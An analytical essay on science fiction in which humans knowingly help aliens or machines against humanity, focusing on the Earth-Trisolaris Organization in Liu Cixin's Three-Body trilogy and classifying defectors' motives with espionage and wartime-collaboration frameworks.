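# Stories in which humans betray humanity to a superior nonhuman power

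## What kind of story this is and how to describe its defectors

Some science fiction imagines people who knowingly help aliens or machines to defeat, rule or replace humanity. The best-known example is the Earth-Trisolaris Organization in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a secret society of disillusioned intellectuals who welcome an alien invasion. The idea is much older. H. G. Wells had a character predict something like it in 1898, and since the 1960s some writers have replaced the aliens with a computer.

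A *defector* here is a person who betrays humanity to a superior *nonhuman power*, meaning aliens or machines. This is broader than the usual sense, since the person doesn't have to cross a border. The stories differ in who defects, why they do it and what they get for it. To compare them, we need a rule for which stories count and some vocabulary for motives. The rule matters because in many invasion stories some human ends up doing the invaders' work, which makes them superficially similar to the stories covered here.

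A story is of this kind when it meets four conditions:

1. A nonhuman power is stronger than humanity, or soon will be.
2. Some humans help it, by acts they could have refused.
3. Those humans know whom they are helping.
4. They have good reason to expect serious harm to humanity as a result, such as mass death, subjection or replacement.

The nonhuman power must be stronger than humanity, because without that imbalance the story becomes one about conscience, with hardly anything in it about surrender or backing the winner. In James Cameron's film *Avatar* (2009), a former marine changes sides and fights against his own species, but he joins the weaker party, a people armed with bows whose moon a human company is mining. Audiences cheer him, and humanity as a whole loses little more than a mine.

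The test for harm is the outcome a helper can foresee, whatever he would call it. Someone who thinks the end of humanity would be good still meets the fourth condition. Otherwise the definition would exclude the most committed defectors because they believe they are doing good.

### Hosts, dupes and grateful subjects

In Robert Heinlein's *The Puppet Masters* (1951), slugs from Titan, Saturn's largest moon, attach themselves to people, take over their bodies and learn everything they know. The hosts hand over secrets and fit slugs to their colleagues' backs. They have no choice, so the story fails the second condition, even though their actions look like mass treason from outside. Heinlein openly compares the slugs with the Russian communists more than once, and American readers in the middle of a Red Scare would have recognized the fear of a *fifth column*, a group inside a society that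 secretly works for its enemy. (The phrase dates from the Spanish Civil War. In 1936 reports credited the Nationalist general Emilio Mola with the boast that four columns were marching on Madrid and a fifth was waiting inside.) A reader can learn a lot from the book about the fear of betrayal, but not why people betray, because the slugs control the hosts and none of them chose to defect.

But choice comes in degrees. K. A. Applegate's *Animorphs* novels for children have a similar parasite, the Yeerk. Most of its hosts are captives, but some volunteer after a front organisation that looks like a community club recruits them. A volunteer's single, irreversible decision is enough to make him a defector, and whatever his body does afterwards is no further evidence about him. Historians of military occupation have had to draw the same line for people acting under threat. Lemmes (2008), in *Collaboration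 in wartime France, 1940–1944*, reserves the word "collaboration" for cooperation that is at least partly chosen, which requires some room for manoeuvre and another option. By this rule, which carries over easily to fiction, a prisoner who digs where the machines tell him to is not a defector, but one who asks to be made foreman may well be.

Deceived helpers are not defectors because they do not meet the third condition, knowing whom they are helping. In Damon Knight's short story "To Serve Man" (1950), aliens arrive with gifts, people gladly cooperate and sign up for trips to the visitors' planet, and a translator finds out too late that the aliens' book on how to serve man is a cookbook. Everyone in the story knows that the visitors are aliens, but not what they want. Knowing whom one is helping has to include at least knowing what they want, or the condition would exclude almost nobody.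 A deceived helper who learns the truth and keeps helping becomes a defector at that point, though his earlier help remains an honest mistake. A helper who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids finding out is harder to classify. It seems reasonable to count him as a defector, since avoiding an answer requires some idea of what it is, but a reader could draw the line elsewhere.

Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) is the most awkward case because the harm itself is in dispute. Alien Overlords station their ships above the major cities and end war and poverty. Rikki Stormgren, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, acts as their go-between despite protests from the Freedom League, which objects that humanity no longer controls its own future. The Overlords' purpose becomes clear decades later, when the last human children merge into a cosmic mind. The adults die out, and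 the Earth is destroyed with only one man left to watch. Clarke leaves room to read this as extinction or as a kind of advancement.

Stormgren could not foresee that ending, so it cannot count against him. He could see that alien rule had made almost everybody safer and richer. Whether such rule is still a serious harm depends on how much one values self-government, and people who value it very highly will call him a traitor. He is best left as a borderline case. A clearer traitor would be someone who knew about the ending, approved of it and helped bring it about.

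Some real people hold a similar view, called AI successionism, which says it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. This is an opinion about an outcome, and a person can hold it without helping a machine against anyone, so holding it does not make someone a defector. Successionists would object to including replacement in a list of harms, but the list is for sorting stories and has no bearing on their argument.

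### The artilleryman on Putney Hill

Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) contains an early version of the defector. After the Martians have beaten the British army, the narrator meets an artilleryman on the edge of Wimbledon Common. The artilleryman expects the Martians to stop smashing things and start catching people systematically, keeping the best in cages. He thinks most captives will settle down. Clerks who spent their lives in fear of dismissal will be glad of the food and roomy quarters, and others will make a religion out of submitting. He expects the Martians to turn a few into pets and teach them tricks, "and some, maybe, they will train to hunt us."

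The narrator protests that no human being would do this. The artilleryman answers, "There's men who'd do it cheerful," and the narrator gives in.

The passage is only a prediction, since no such hunter appears in the novel and the Martians die of disease before they could have trained one. The passage is also unclear about whether the hunters have a choice. "Train" is a word for dogs, and a man bred in a cage to hunt other men would be closer to Heinlein's hosts than to a traitor. But "cheerful" favors reading the hunters as traitors, because it makes them willing. The artilleryman doesn't explain their reasons. He takes it as obvious that such men exist and calls it nonsense to pretend otherwise.

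It is unclear how far Wells meant readers to trust the artilleryman. Within a few pages he turns out to have spent a week on a tunnel that the narrator could have dug in a day, and he prefers champagne and cards to digging. His plan for the free remnant of humanity is partly to keep out of the Martians' way by living in the drains, stealing nothing and seeming harmless, though he also wants to send spies among them and dreams of capturing a fighting machine. The narrator is the only person in the chapter who accuses himself of treachery. Looking out from the roof that night after hours of card games, he feels "a traitor to my wife and to my kind", though he has only stopped trying for a day and has not helped the Martians. The four conditions are much stricter than his idea of betrayal. They exclude despair, idleness and making the best of things, all of which are probably more common than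 active help in any defeat.

### Four letters for a motive

Intelligence services summarize the reasons people betray as MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion and ego. Randy Burkett explains each motive in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2013. He counts as money the things it buys, such as security, schooling for one's children or a way out of a bad place. Ideology means belief in the other side's cause. The C can stand for coercion or compromise, and usually involves a foreign service blackmailing or offering to rescue someone who has done something punishable. Ego covers the wish to feel important, and Burkett includes revenge under it, such as that of an officer passed over for promotion.

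Suppose an alien fleet is three years away, and a radar engineer sends it a map of the gaps in Earth's defences. If she does it for a place on one of the ships, her motive is money in Burkett's broad sense. If she thinks the aliens would run the planet better, it is ideology. If they have found out that she caused a fatal accident and threaten to expose her, it is coercion. If her superiors ignored her work for twenty years and the aliens are the first to admire it, it is ego. She could have all four motives at once.

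The example also shows that the scheme does not always separate money from coercion cleanly. A human spymaster who promises an agent safety is offering a reward, because the agent was already reasonably safe. When the power making the promise is about to kill nearly everyone, the same offer is both a bribe and a threat. A workable convention is to classify it as money when the defector seeks the bargain, and as coercion when the power singles her out and leaves her no tolerable alternative. Some cases will still fall between the two.

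Practitioners have doubts about MICE even for human spies. Payne and Mienie (2023) describe a version with a fifth letter, G for grievance. Their example is Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain and felt he had been unfairly passed over for promotion. Burkett lists him under ideology. Both may be right, which suggests that one letter per person is too few. Burkett thinks the framework has outlived its usefulness. He calls its explanations superficial and would rather train recruiters in the psychology of influence, such as people's tendency to return favours and stick to earlier commitments. He also wonders whether a motive such as revenge, which may be enough to start someone spying, can sustain them for decades.

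These complaints come from someone who wants to recruit agents, and a crude checklist does less damage when used to sort characters. His last point is still useful here, and it helps to ask separately why a defector begins and why he stays.

### Working with the occupier and wanting him to win

MICE suits spies, who betray a society that has not been conquered. Many fictional defectors act after the nonhuman power has taken over, and terms from the history of occupied Europe describe them better. A *collaborator* works with an occupying power, for whatever reason. A *collaborationist* is a collaborator who supports the occupier's cause.

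The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann drew this distinction in 1968, writing about France under German occupation. He separated "state collaboration", the policy of the French government at Vichy, from collaborationism, which grew out of political identification with the German cause. Lemmes describes state collaboration as a strategic choice of what looked like the lesser evil, made in the interest of the state and on the assumption that Germany would win. EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, describes state collaboration as a matter of necessity, aimed at keeping public order and the economy going, and collaborationism as individual and a matter of conviction.

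In a hypothetical story, machines have taken a port city. The harbour director keeps the cranes running and gives the machines his shipping lists because the city will starve otherwise and he is sure the war is over. A newspaper editor in the same city writes that the human age deserved to end and complains that the machines are too lenient. Both are collaborators, but only the editor is a collaborationist. If the machines started to lose, the director would probably stop helping them and the editor would probably fight on, which is an obvious way to tell the two apart.

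The French record shows why that test can fail. According to Lemmes, the Vichy government never questioned its policy, even after its assumption of a German victory had collapsed, because by then its own survival depended on the Germans. The harbour director could end up in the same position. Once he has handed over enough people along with the shipping lists, he has his own reasons to fear a human victory, even if he has never come to like the machines.

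The line blurs in other ways too. Vichy and the collaborationists in Paris shared anticommunism and antisemitism, and Lemmes ultimately treats the difference between them as one of degree. EHNE notes that many extreme collaborationists thought of themselves as patriots, so a fictional character who claims to betray humanity for its own good has real predecessors. Other collaborators were careerists. In an essay excerpted by History News Network, Anne Applebaum describes "social misfits and political deviants" who would never have had successful careers in normal times and who saw that the occupation improved their prospects. Such a person may recite the occupier's creed energetically, and often no one can tell from his actions whether he believes it. In fiction, whether readers can tell depends on how much of his mind the author shows.

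### What a story can be evidence of

Louis Malle's film *Lacombe, Lucien* (1974) is about a French peasant boy who joins the Gestapo's local helpers. Jankowski's *In Defense of Fiction* opens with Malle's description of him as someone who could equally have joined the resistance and who "enters the service of the Gestapo by accident". The resistance turns him down, and one night he ends up joining the Gestapo's helpers instead. Accident is not one of the motives in MICE, so the film suggests a route into collaboration that a checklist would miss. The film cannot show whether real people took that route, or how many did, which would require police files, trials and membership lists.

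Science fiction has the same limitation and a further one, because no human has ever had the chance to side with a nonhuman power, so there are no records to check. A novel can be evidence of what people believed, but even a vivid one should not be treated as a case study. A defector who convinces readers shows that the author, and the audience that accepted the book, found that kind of person and motive believable at the time. Wells's narrator cannot answer the claim that men would hunt men for the Martians, and Wells evidently expected readers in 1898 to feel some of the same difficulty.

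Stories need careful reading even as evidence of what people believe, because authors also choose motives for dramatic effect. A traitor's philosophy gives a writer more material for speeches than a traitor's debts do. If fictional defectors turn out to be mostly ideologues, this may be part of the reason, and the pattern would be weak evidence about real betrayal. In one study that Burkett cites, most of the Americans caught spying gave money as their only or main motive.

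## The Earth-Trisolaris Organization in The Three-Body Problem

The founders of the Earth-Trisolaris Organization (ETO) betray humanity because of their opinion of it, not for money, and one of them spends an inherited fortune on the cause. Liu Cixin devotes much of the novel to showing how they formed that opinion. The aliens they serve, the Trisolarans, live four light-years away on a planet with three suns. Nobody can reliably predict how three bodies pulling on one another will move (hence the title), and the planet swings between mild periods and lethal heat or cold. Trisolaran civilization has collapsed and restarted hundreds of times, and the Trisolarans want somewhere safer to live.

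The novel came out in China as a serial in 2006 and as a book in 2008. Erney (2021), in *Ecological Science Fiction with Chinese Characteristics*, notes that Ken Liu's English translation opens with three chapters set in the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign of 1966 to 1976 against supposed class enemies. In the Chinese book, Liu Cixin moved this material to a later chapter because he worried it might be politically sensitive. Readers of the translation therefore meet the traitor as a victim before they know about any betrayal, while readers of the Chinese book start with a thriller about scientists in trouble.

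### How Ye Wenjie comes to answer

*The Three-Body Problem* (Liu, 2014) introduces Ye Wenjie in 1967 at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Red Guards, the young militants of the Cultural Revolution, have put her father, the physics professor Ye Zhetai, on a stage in front of thousands of people. Their accusations include teaching relativity and the big bang theory. His wife, also a physicist, denounces him. He answers the charges calmly, with evidence, and four fourteen-year-old girls beat him to death with their belt buckles. Two janitors hold Ye Wenjie back and warn her that she will die too if she goes to him. Afterwards she walks to the home of her former academic adviser, her closest friend, and finds that the woman has killed herself.

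Two years later Ye is cutting down trees in the far north with a state labour corps. A reporter, Bai Mulin, shares her dismay at the logging and lends her *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about the damage that pesticides do. Ye had considered spraying crops normal, or at worst neutral. She reasons that if it is destructive, many other respectable acts may be evil too, and that evil may be made of the same material as humanity, as an iceberg is of the same material as the ocean. She concludes that people can no more reform themselves than lift themselves off the ground by their own hair: "To achieve moral awakening required a force outside the human race." The narrator says this thought set the direction of her life, though she has not yet heard of any such force.

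Bai has drafted a letter to Beijing protesting against the logging, and Ye copies it out for him because his hands are shaking from a day with a chain saw. The letter angers the authorities, and Bai, terrified, lets them believe that Ye wrote it and stole the book. The narrator states that he never planned to frame her. An official named Cheng Lihua comes to Ye's cell and offers to treat the case lightly if she signs a report of her dead father's conversations, which somebody means to use against people in the nuclear weapons programme. Ye says she knows nothing about the conversations and refuses to sign. Cheng empties a bucket of water over her and her blanket and leaves her in the Inner Mongolian winter.

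This scene rules out coercion, the C in MICE, as an easy explanation for her later treason. She risks her life rather than testify falsely against strangers, even though she has already decided that humanity is beyond repair.

A staffing problem saves Ye. Red Coast, a secret military base nearby with an enormous antenna, needs an astrophysicist, and she published a paper on the sun in 1966. The chief engineer, Yang Weining, once her father's student, has run out of alternatives because the army has no specialist of its own and outsiders refuse the isolation. Two possible candidates even preferred to stay in labour camps. Yang warns Ye that if she enters she may "never leave for the rest of your life", and she goes straight in. To fill a post, the army has put a political prisoner with nothing to go back to beside one of the most powerful transmitters on Earth. Many people in the novel have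 suffered as she has, but very few have access to such equipment.

At Red Coast she discovers that the sun can amplify a radio signal. The base's political officer, Lei Zhicheng, forbids a test because the red sun symbolized Mao, and firing a beam at it might look like an attack on him. She secretly sends a message anyway. Eight years pass, the time a radio signal takes to reach Trisolaris and return. By then, according to LitCharts' *The Three-Body Problem*, an online study guide to the novel, her reading in history and philosophy and the news of the nuclear standoff have confirmed her hatred of humanity. She has married Yang, mostly out of gratitude, and is deeply lonely.

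A pacifist at a Trisolaran listening post replies on his own initiative with a warning: "Do not answer!" He explains that his people cannot find Earth unless somebody there replies, and that if somebody does, they will conquer it. Ye hides the file and sends her answer at sunrise, which Erney quotes: "Come here! I will help you conquer this world." She adds that human civilization can no longer solve its own problems and says, "We need your force to intervene."

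Ye Wenjie's use of the word "conquer" shows that she is a defector. She invites the Trisolarans knowing that they will invade, because one of them has just told her so.

Lei has also received the message. On 21 October 1979, Ye kills him and her husband, whose child she is carrying. Everyone believes the deaths were an accident. Liu recounts the murders through the transcript of an interrogation decades later, in which Ye confesses without visible emotion.

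Later events help explain why Ye remains a traitor. As the political climate softens, village children come to her for help with the university entrance examination, and the villagers take her in. Liu writes that a little lake of meltwater appeared in "the frozen tundra of her soul". Then she meets the former Red Guards who killed her father, and none of them apologises. One describes a film in which a child at a dead Red Guard's grave asks whether such people were heroes or enemies. An adult answers no to both and says they are "history". Ye could not have recalled her message by this time, but she could have warned somebody about it, and for a while she might have wanted to. After the meeting, she looks for an ally.

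### Mike Evans and the oil money

She finds one in the hills of north-west China, where she has gone to choose a site for an observatory. Mike Evans, a white American, is planting trees on a bare hillside to save a subspecies of brown swallow. The villagers call him Bethune, after a Canadian surgeon whom Mao made famous. When Ye asks which people he is trying to save, he loses his temper and asks, "Why does one have to save people to be considered a hero?"

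Evans is the son of an oil billionaire. When he was twelve, one of his father's tankers spilled its oil, and he watched seabirds die in the slick. His father told him that species were disappearing everywhere, so a few birds made no difference, and that civilization was a game whose first rule was to keep human beings alive and comfortable. Evans built a philosophy on the opposite principle, "All lives are equal", and called it pan-species communism. He considers it "a natural continuation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights". Erney sees it as the most extreme conclusion of the philosopher Peter Singer's case against speciesism, the habit of favouring one's own species simply because it is one's own.

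That tenet implies that humans should give up their privileges, not that they should be killed. If all lives are equal, several billion human lives matter a great deal. Evans comes to support extermination only because he loses faith that humans will ever give up those privileges. He and Ye meet again years later on the same hill. He has inherited everything from his father, but the money doesn't help, because two villages competing for timber have been felling trees faster than he could plant them. He had hoped that Buddhist societies would care more for other species than Christian ones, and he has decided that people are the same everywhere. Ye tells him about the Trisolarans. He promises his fortune to the cause, and they shake hands as comrades.

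More years pass before Ye learns what he has done with it. LitCharts describes her arrival on the *Judgment Day*, a ship in the middle of the Atlantic with a parabolic antenna like the one at Red Coast. The ship is a converted oil tanker. Evans has re-established contact with the Trisolarans, whose fleet has already left and will arrive in about 450 years. He has also named an organisation and gathered its first members, and he asks Ye to be its commander. She accepts, but from the beginning Evans has the ship, the money and the antenna.

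### Who joins, and how the game finds them

Late in the novel, about three hundred members meet in an abandoned chemical plant. SuperSummary's *The Three-Body Problem*, another study guide, quotes Liu's description of the people who come to such meetings as "celebrities and elites of various fields". The ETO attracts scientists, officials and other educated people, and acquires a private army and a few small nuclear weapons. Most governments leave it alone because they think it is too silly and extreme to worry about.

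Liu explains why the ETO drew its members from the educated. It tried to recruit ordinary people and failed. It concluded that they lacked the educated person's deep understanding of humanity's dark side and, more importantly, that modern science and philosophy had influenced them less. They still felt "an overwhelming, instinctual identification with their own species", and betraying the whole of it "was unimaginable for them". Intellectuals had already learned to look at humanity from outside, and Liu writes that human civilization "had finally given birth to a strong force of alienation".

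So education supposedly gives people reasons to condemn humanity and weakens the instinct that would stop them from acting on those reasons. Shi Qiang, a detective in the novel, unintentionally suggests a more ordinary explanation. When asked whether he ever looks at the stars and wonders, he says that he has a mortgage, his children's college fees and an endless stream of cases, and no energy left for philosophy.

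The organisation finds many of its recruits through a virtual-reality game called *Three Body*. Players must work out the pattern of the suns in a world whose civilization keeps burning or freezing. Figures from human history help or hinder them. Aristotle introduces Galileo, and the first emperor of China arranges thirty million soldiers into a computer. LitCharts interprets these familiar figures as a way to make Trisolaris palatable to people just learning of it. The organisers invite players who get far enough to meet in person, and recruit those who sympathise with Trisolaris.

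At one such meeting, a biologist named Pan Han reveals that Trisolaris is real. The guests, who include a philosopher, an author and a software executive, discuss what an invasion would mean. The philosopher argues that if the Spanish had not intervened against the Aztecs, a dark and bloody empire would have spread across the Americas, and democracy there would have come much later or never. The executive replies that the conquistadors were murderers and robbers. The philosopher doesn't deny it, but he considers humanity "terminally ill" and would welcome the Trisolarans whatever they turn out to be like.

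He judges a conquest by what later inhabitants of the conquered land gained and leaves out what happened to the Aztecs, without noticing that he and everyone else in the room would be in the Aztecs' position.

The game works well as a recruiting device because it attracts people who enjoy hard problems and can spare weeks for them, and it gets them to care about a dying civilization before they have to choose a side. But recruiting through a difficult physics puzzle must also skew the membership toward educated people, even if farmers and bus drivers would be just as ready to betray humanity. The ETO bases its theory about common people partly on its failed attempts to recruit them, but those attempts might have failed for more mundane reasons than loyalty.

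Playing the game well also doesn't show whether someone wants Trisolaris to win or is only curious about it. Wang Miao, a nanomaterials researcher working with the police, plays well, gets his invitation and leads the authorities to the chemical plant.

### Three factions and a murder

By the time of that meeting the members have split over what they want from the invasion.

The Adventists, led by Evans, want the Trisolarans to destroy humanity. LitCharts lists inequality, environmental destruction and war among their grievances. They hold almost no beliefs about the aliens, but Evans doesn't see this as a problem: "We don't know what extraterrestrial civilization is like, but we know humanity." Some Adventists began as idealists. Raphael, an Israeli, lost his fourteen-year-old son in an accident and donated the boy's kidney to a Palestinian girl, hoping that the two peoples might live in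 peace. He and many others on both sides worked toward that goal, but the killing continued. "Desperation turned me from a pacifist into an extremist", he tells the meeting.

The Redemptionists are drawn to the Trisolarans themselves. They have made a religion of the Trisolarans, whom they know to exist and call "Lord". A line from the Chinese text, posted by a reader on Goodreads, says that a civilization as childish as humanity's can hardly resist the pull of a higher one. The Redemptionists believe that humans and Trisolarans should coexist, and they aim to save the Trisolarans by solving the three-body problem, which would let the Trisolarans predict their catastrophes. They treat the mathematics as an act of worship. The physicist Shen Yufei, one of their leaders, finds a gifted recluse named Wei Cheng working on the problem with pen and paper in a monastery. She offers him computing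 power and later marries him.

The Survivors are a smaller group that forms later. They expect the invaders to win and hope that, in return for help, the Trisolarans will spare their descendants while everyone else dies. They don't resent humanity or revere the aliens. Burkett's broad idea of money fits their motive fairly well, although the reward would go to people born centuries after the deal, and nobody could force the Trisolarans to honor it.

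It is less clear that every Redemptionist is a defector in the sense used here. Ye read the warning herself, but a member who joined through the game has heard about the aliens mainly from its sympathetic portrayal and from what Evans chooses to share, and may sincerely expect coexistence. Still, members open meetings with a chant in which the commander calls for an end to human tyranny and the crowd answers that the world belongs to Trisolaris. Members who join in that chant have been told enough to foresee humanity's subjection, if not its extinction.

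Pan Han, an Adventist, kills Shen Yufei, a Redemptionist, because her husband, Wei Cheng, might solve the three-body problem. A solution would let the Trisolarans stay where they were instead of coming to Earth. Adventists would oppose this outcome, which Redemptionists would count as salvation, because it would leave humanity alive and in charge. When the members question Pan at the chemical plant, he admits the killing at once and calls Shen a traitor. Each faction needs the other's project to fail, even though they can share a slogan, a commander and a game for years.

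Shen's work probably could not have kept the Trisolarans at home, so Pan may have murdered her to prevent something that was never going to happen. The fleet had already left, and the game shows Trisolaran scientists calculating that one of the suns will eventually swallow the planet, even if its inhabitants learn to predict the suns' movements.

He is also a poor example of his faction's purity. He ran the ETO's Environmental Branch, which was supposed to cause ecological disasters to make people loathe their own species. Other members accuse him of using the branch to become famous by predicting the disasters and, in SuperSummary's account, to become rich. He joined the organisation for ideological reasons, and money and ego seem to have kept him comfortable there.

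Ye makes Pan Han recite the ETO's programme: humanity can no longer solve its own problems or control its inventions, so the ETO asks the Trisolarans to come and reform it. He urges her to declare her support for the Adventists. She answers that the Adventists do not share that programme, condemns him for murdering Shen, and has a follower break his neck. She then tells those who remain that she trusts they are all Redemptionists.

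### What the Trisolarans want and what Evans hides

The Trisolarans are far ahead of humanity now, but their fleet needs 450 years to reach Earth, and human science is speeding up. Humans might be the stronger side by the time the fleet arrives, so the Trisolarans want the ETO to help them stop human science.

Ye tells the meeting that the Lord's first target is Wang's nanomaterials. LitCharts explains that people could use them to build giant ladders into space and perhaps prevent the fleet from landing. The members therefore work to frighten or discredit researchers. The Trisolarans do far more damage by turning protons into tiny supercomputers and sending two of them ahead of the fleet. These spoil the results of physics experiments and so "lock" human science at its present level. Several scientists, including Ye's daughter, Yang Dong, kill themselves when physics stops making sense.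 When Wang asks Ye how her daughter died, she tells him only that "compared to our Lord, everything we do is meaningless."

The Trisolarans no longer seem to need the ETO once the protons are at work. They stopped sending it messages four years before Ye's arrest. Their first message to people outside the organisation is "You're bugs!", with no apparent exception for members.

Ye knows very little of what the Trisolarans have said in the meantime. "I started the fire, but I couldn't control how it burnt", she tells her interrogator. LitCharts recounts her complaint that the Adventists receive the messages aboard the *Judgment Day*, keep them from everyone else, and secretly send their own replies. They also alter some of what they pass on. She tried to build a third transmitting base to bypass them. She couldn't bring herself to destroy the ship, because the messages on board are scripture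 to the Redemptionists.

The withheld messages would have mattered to her. An international force seizes the ship and captures material that includes an account of Trisolaris. A single ruler, the princeps, governs Trisolaris, which has no art or literature. Its people value "calmness and numbness" because those traits help them survive. The account includes the trial of the pacifist who sent the warning. He tells the princeps that he is tired of a life that is only a fight for survival. The princeps replies that Trisolaris once had free societies with rich cultures, and that they were the least able to survive.

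Evans had good reason to keep this from the Redemptionists. LitCharts observes that they filled the gaps between messages with an imagined Lord. If they had seen the fuller record, Evans might have lost most of his organisation.

### Ye's argument

Put together from what she thinks in the forest, what she transmits and what she says under questioning, Ye's case for inviting the Trisolarans has three premises:

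1. Humanity cannot reform itself.
2. A power from outside could reform it.
3. A civilization advanced enough to cross the space between stars will be morally advanced as well.

The last one is necessary because an outsider strong enough to reform humanity is also strong enough to enslave or kill it, and Ye needs some reason to expect reform instead. She knows almost nothing about the Trisolarans, so she infers their morals from their technology.

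Ye argues for the first premise mostly by analogy. The iceberg analogy presents evil as part of what people are made of, and the analogy of a man lifting himself by the hair makes self-reform look physically impossible. But a society has many members, and some can push others to change. The book that led her to despair, Carson's *Silent Spring*, is a good example. Carson persuaded other people to stop doing something harmful, and in 1972, three years after Ye reads the book in the novel, the United States banned most uses of the pesticide DDT. Ye could not have known that in 1969, but she has met Bai, who wrote a letter out of what the narrator calls a real sense of responsibility and then sacrificed her out of fear. His conduct is evidence both for and against her premise, but she counts only the evidence for it.

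Even if Ye Wenjie is right that humanity needs an outside force to reform, it does not follow that an outside force could reform it. Liu never tests whether one could, because nobody on Trisolaris is interested in reforming humanity.

The plot refutes the third premise. The Trisolarans can cross interstellar space and pack a computer into a proton, and they plan to take the Earth because they need it. Their ruler wants his subjects to understand that "the destruction of civilizations is a common occurrence". Ye needs science and morality to have advanced together in this species, and they haven't, though one ruthless species would not disprove a general tendency. Liu also gives a reason the tendency might fail elsewhere. On Trisolaris, the disasters that forced technology forward also killed off the gentler societies.

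Ye had some evidence of this before she replied. A Trisolaran had warned her that his people would conquer Earth. His warning also showed that at least one Trisolaran had a conscience. He wasn't typical, since he had to write in secret, but a person determined to hope might have thought he was.

The Adventists' position survives if the third premise is false. They want humanity destroyed, so the invaders need only be able and willing to do it. Evans can read the Trisolarans' messages for years without changing his mind because proof that they are merciless, which ruins Ye's plan, is welcome to him. An opponent would have to argue with him about whether human extinction is bad.

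Evans, however, does need to believe that the aliens will treat other species better than humans do. He joined for the sake of the swallows, and if all lives are equal, replacing humanity would not help otherwise. Erney calls the members' confidence in this an "implausible faith". A people that has given up its own art to survive is unlikely to make an effort to protect swallows. Evans's remark that "we know humanity" assumes, without evidence, that no ruler of the planet could be worse. Raphael's position is bleaker and harder to refute, since he no longer hopes for anything to follow humanity.

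### The charge against intellectuals and environmentalists

The ETO is a conspiracy of professors and nature lovers, and some readers think the novel portrays such people as traitors by temperament. Erney admires the book but calls its environmentalists Evans and Pan "caricatures" and "strawmen more than spacemen". He thinks Evans changes too quickly from a bird lover into a man content to see millions die. He finds no harmless environmentalist in the cast except Wang, whose environmentalism is limited to photographing empty landscapes. Gwennaël Gaffric, who translated the novel into French, sees in it a critique of deep ecology, the school of environmental thought that values nonhuman life independently of its use to people.

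The complaint about intellectuals is even more uncomfortable because of where the story begins. The Red Guards persecute scholars because they suspect them of loyalty to something other than the people. A logger watches Bai grieve over a three-hundred-year-old tree and mutters, "Intellectuals always make a fuss about nothing", with a glance at Ye. Cheng tells Ye, "The more books you read, the more confused you become." Ye later draws a sweeping conclusion from a book and betrays the human race. A hostile reader could say that the persecutors were right about her before she had done anything.

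Defenders answer that the persecution made her what she is. In a 2016 interview that Erney quotes, Ken Liu said that Liu Cixin could think of only two historical events that would make someone despair of human nature enough to trust an outside power: the Holocaust and the Cultural Revolution. LitCharts reads her invitation to the Trisolarans as re-enacting her private trauma on all of humanity. On this account, education matters much less than what she saw in 1967 and the years that followed.

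The defence is convincing in Ye's case. Each step has a cause, and several could have gone differently if Bai had kept his nerve, if Red Coast had found another astrophysicist, or perhaps if one of the Red Guards had apologised. The intellectuals around her also behave differently from one another. Her father dies for saying what the evidence shows, and her mother denounces him to protect herself. Wang and the physicist Ding Yi, the late Yang Dong's partner, end up on humanity's side. The uneducated characters are no better as a class, since most of the people who beat others, cut down trees and burn things in these chapters have never read Carson.

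The defence does not cover the rest of the organisation. Liu describes Evans's childhood briefly and spends a paragraph on Raphael. To explain the membership as a whole, he offers only the claim that science and philosophy dissolve loyalty to the species, which is about educated people in general and does not involve the Cultural Revolution. The narrator ends up stating this claim directly, and nobody in the book contradicts it, although the phrase "The ETO concluded" supports reading it as the ETO's own flattering theory about itself for a sentence or two.

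The evidence on the environmentalists is more evenly divided. Their facts are right. Bai's letter about erosion and silt is sound, the forests do disappear, and the oil does kill the birds. Erney ends by calling the book's treatment of the subject radically ambiguous. Liu leaves out the many people who are as angry as Evans about a dying species but respond by planting more trees.

The best answer to the charge of anti-intellectualism is the Trisolaran pacifist who warned Ye. He is a defector too, betraying a strong civilization to protect a weaker one he has never seen, but he is not a scholar. He describes himself to the princeps as "an ordinary man living at the bottom of society", without wealth, status, love or hope, and says that if he can save a beautiful distant world, his life has not been wasted. According to the ETO's theory, betraying his own species should have been unimaginable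 to him.

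## Collaborators in the sequels and the television versions

The Trisolarans seem to have no further use for the ETO by the end of *The Three-Body Problem*, but in the sequel, *The Dark Forest* (2008), they need it again because they struggle to understand lies. They communicate by displaying their thoughts, so for them thinking and speaking are the same act. In an earlier conversation that opens the book, Mike Evans tries to explain "Little Red Riding Hood" to a Trisolaran. The Trisolaran cannot see why the wolf would talk to people it means to eat, since talking would reveal its intentions. Once it understands that humans can hide their thoughts, it is afraid of them.

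The United Nations builds a defence on this weakness. The Trisolarans have sent proton-sized computers called sophons to Earth, which can watch and listen to everything people do but cannot read minds. So the UN appoints four strategists, the Wallfacers, who each make a plan for the war and keep it in their heads. They have almost unlimited resources and may mislead everyone, including the people who carry out their orders.

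The ETO responds by recruiting Wallbreakers. According to Fandom's reader-written timeline of the trilogy, each has one Wallfacer to unmask. The sophons record what the Wallfacer says and does, and the Wallbreaker, who knows how people deceive one another, works out his real plan.

### A Wallbreaker and her husband

One of these pairs is a married couple, Bill Hines and Keiko Yamasuki. Hines is an English neuroscientist and a former President of the European Commission, and Yamasuki does brain research with him. They hibernate for eight years to wait for faster computers. Hines then invents the mental seal, a device that permanently fixes a belief in someone's mind, whatever the evidence. Many officers in Earth's new space forces privately expect to lose the war. Hines offers them the seal so that they can choose to believe in victory, and a Faith Center opens for volunteers.

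Hines himself thinks humanity will lose. He has secretly reversed the device, so the volunteers come out certain of defeat. He hopes that officers who are sure of losing will flee in their ships, which would save at least a few people. He can't propose this openly because most of humanity regards escape as a crime against those left behind.

According to Fandom, Yamasuki discovers the plan moments before the couple hibernate a second time, for 185 years. They wake in a prosperous age when people expect to beat the Trisolarans easily and soon abolish the Wallfacer Project. Yamasuki tells Hines that she is his Wallbreaker, explains his plan to him, and later kills herself.

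By then the exposure helps the Trisolarans very little, since their first probe destroys nearly the whole human fleet that same year without her. Her death also makes it unlikely that she did it for a reward. She had already crossed two centuries in hibernation, and if she had wanted a place in the Trisolarans' world, she could have waited to claim it.

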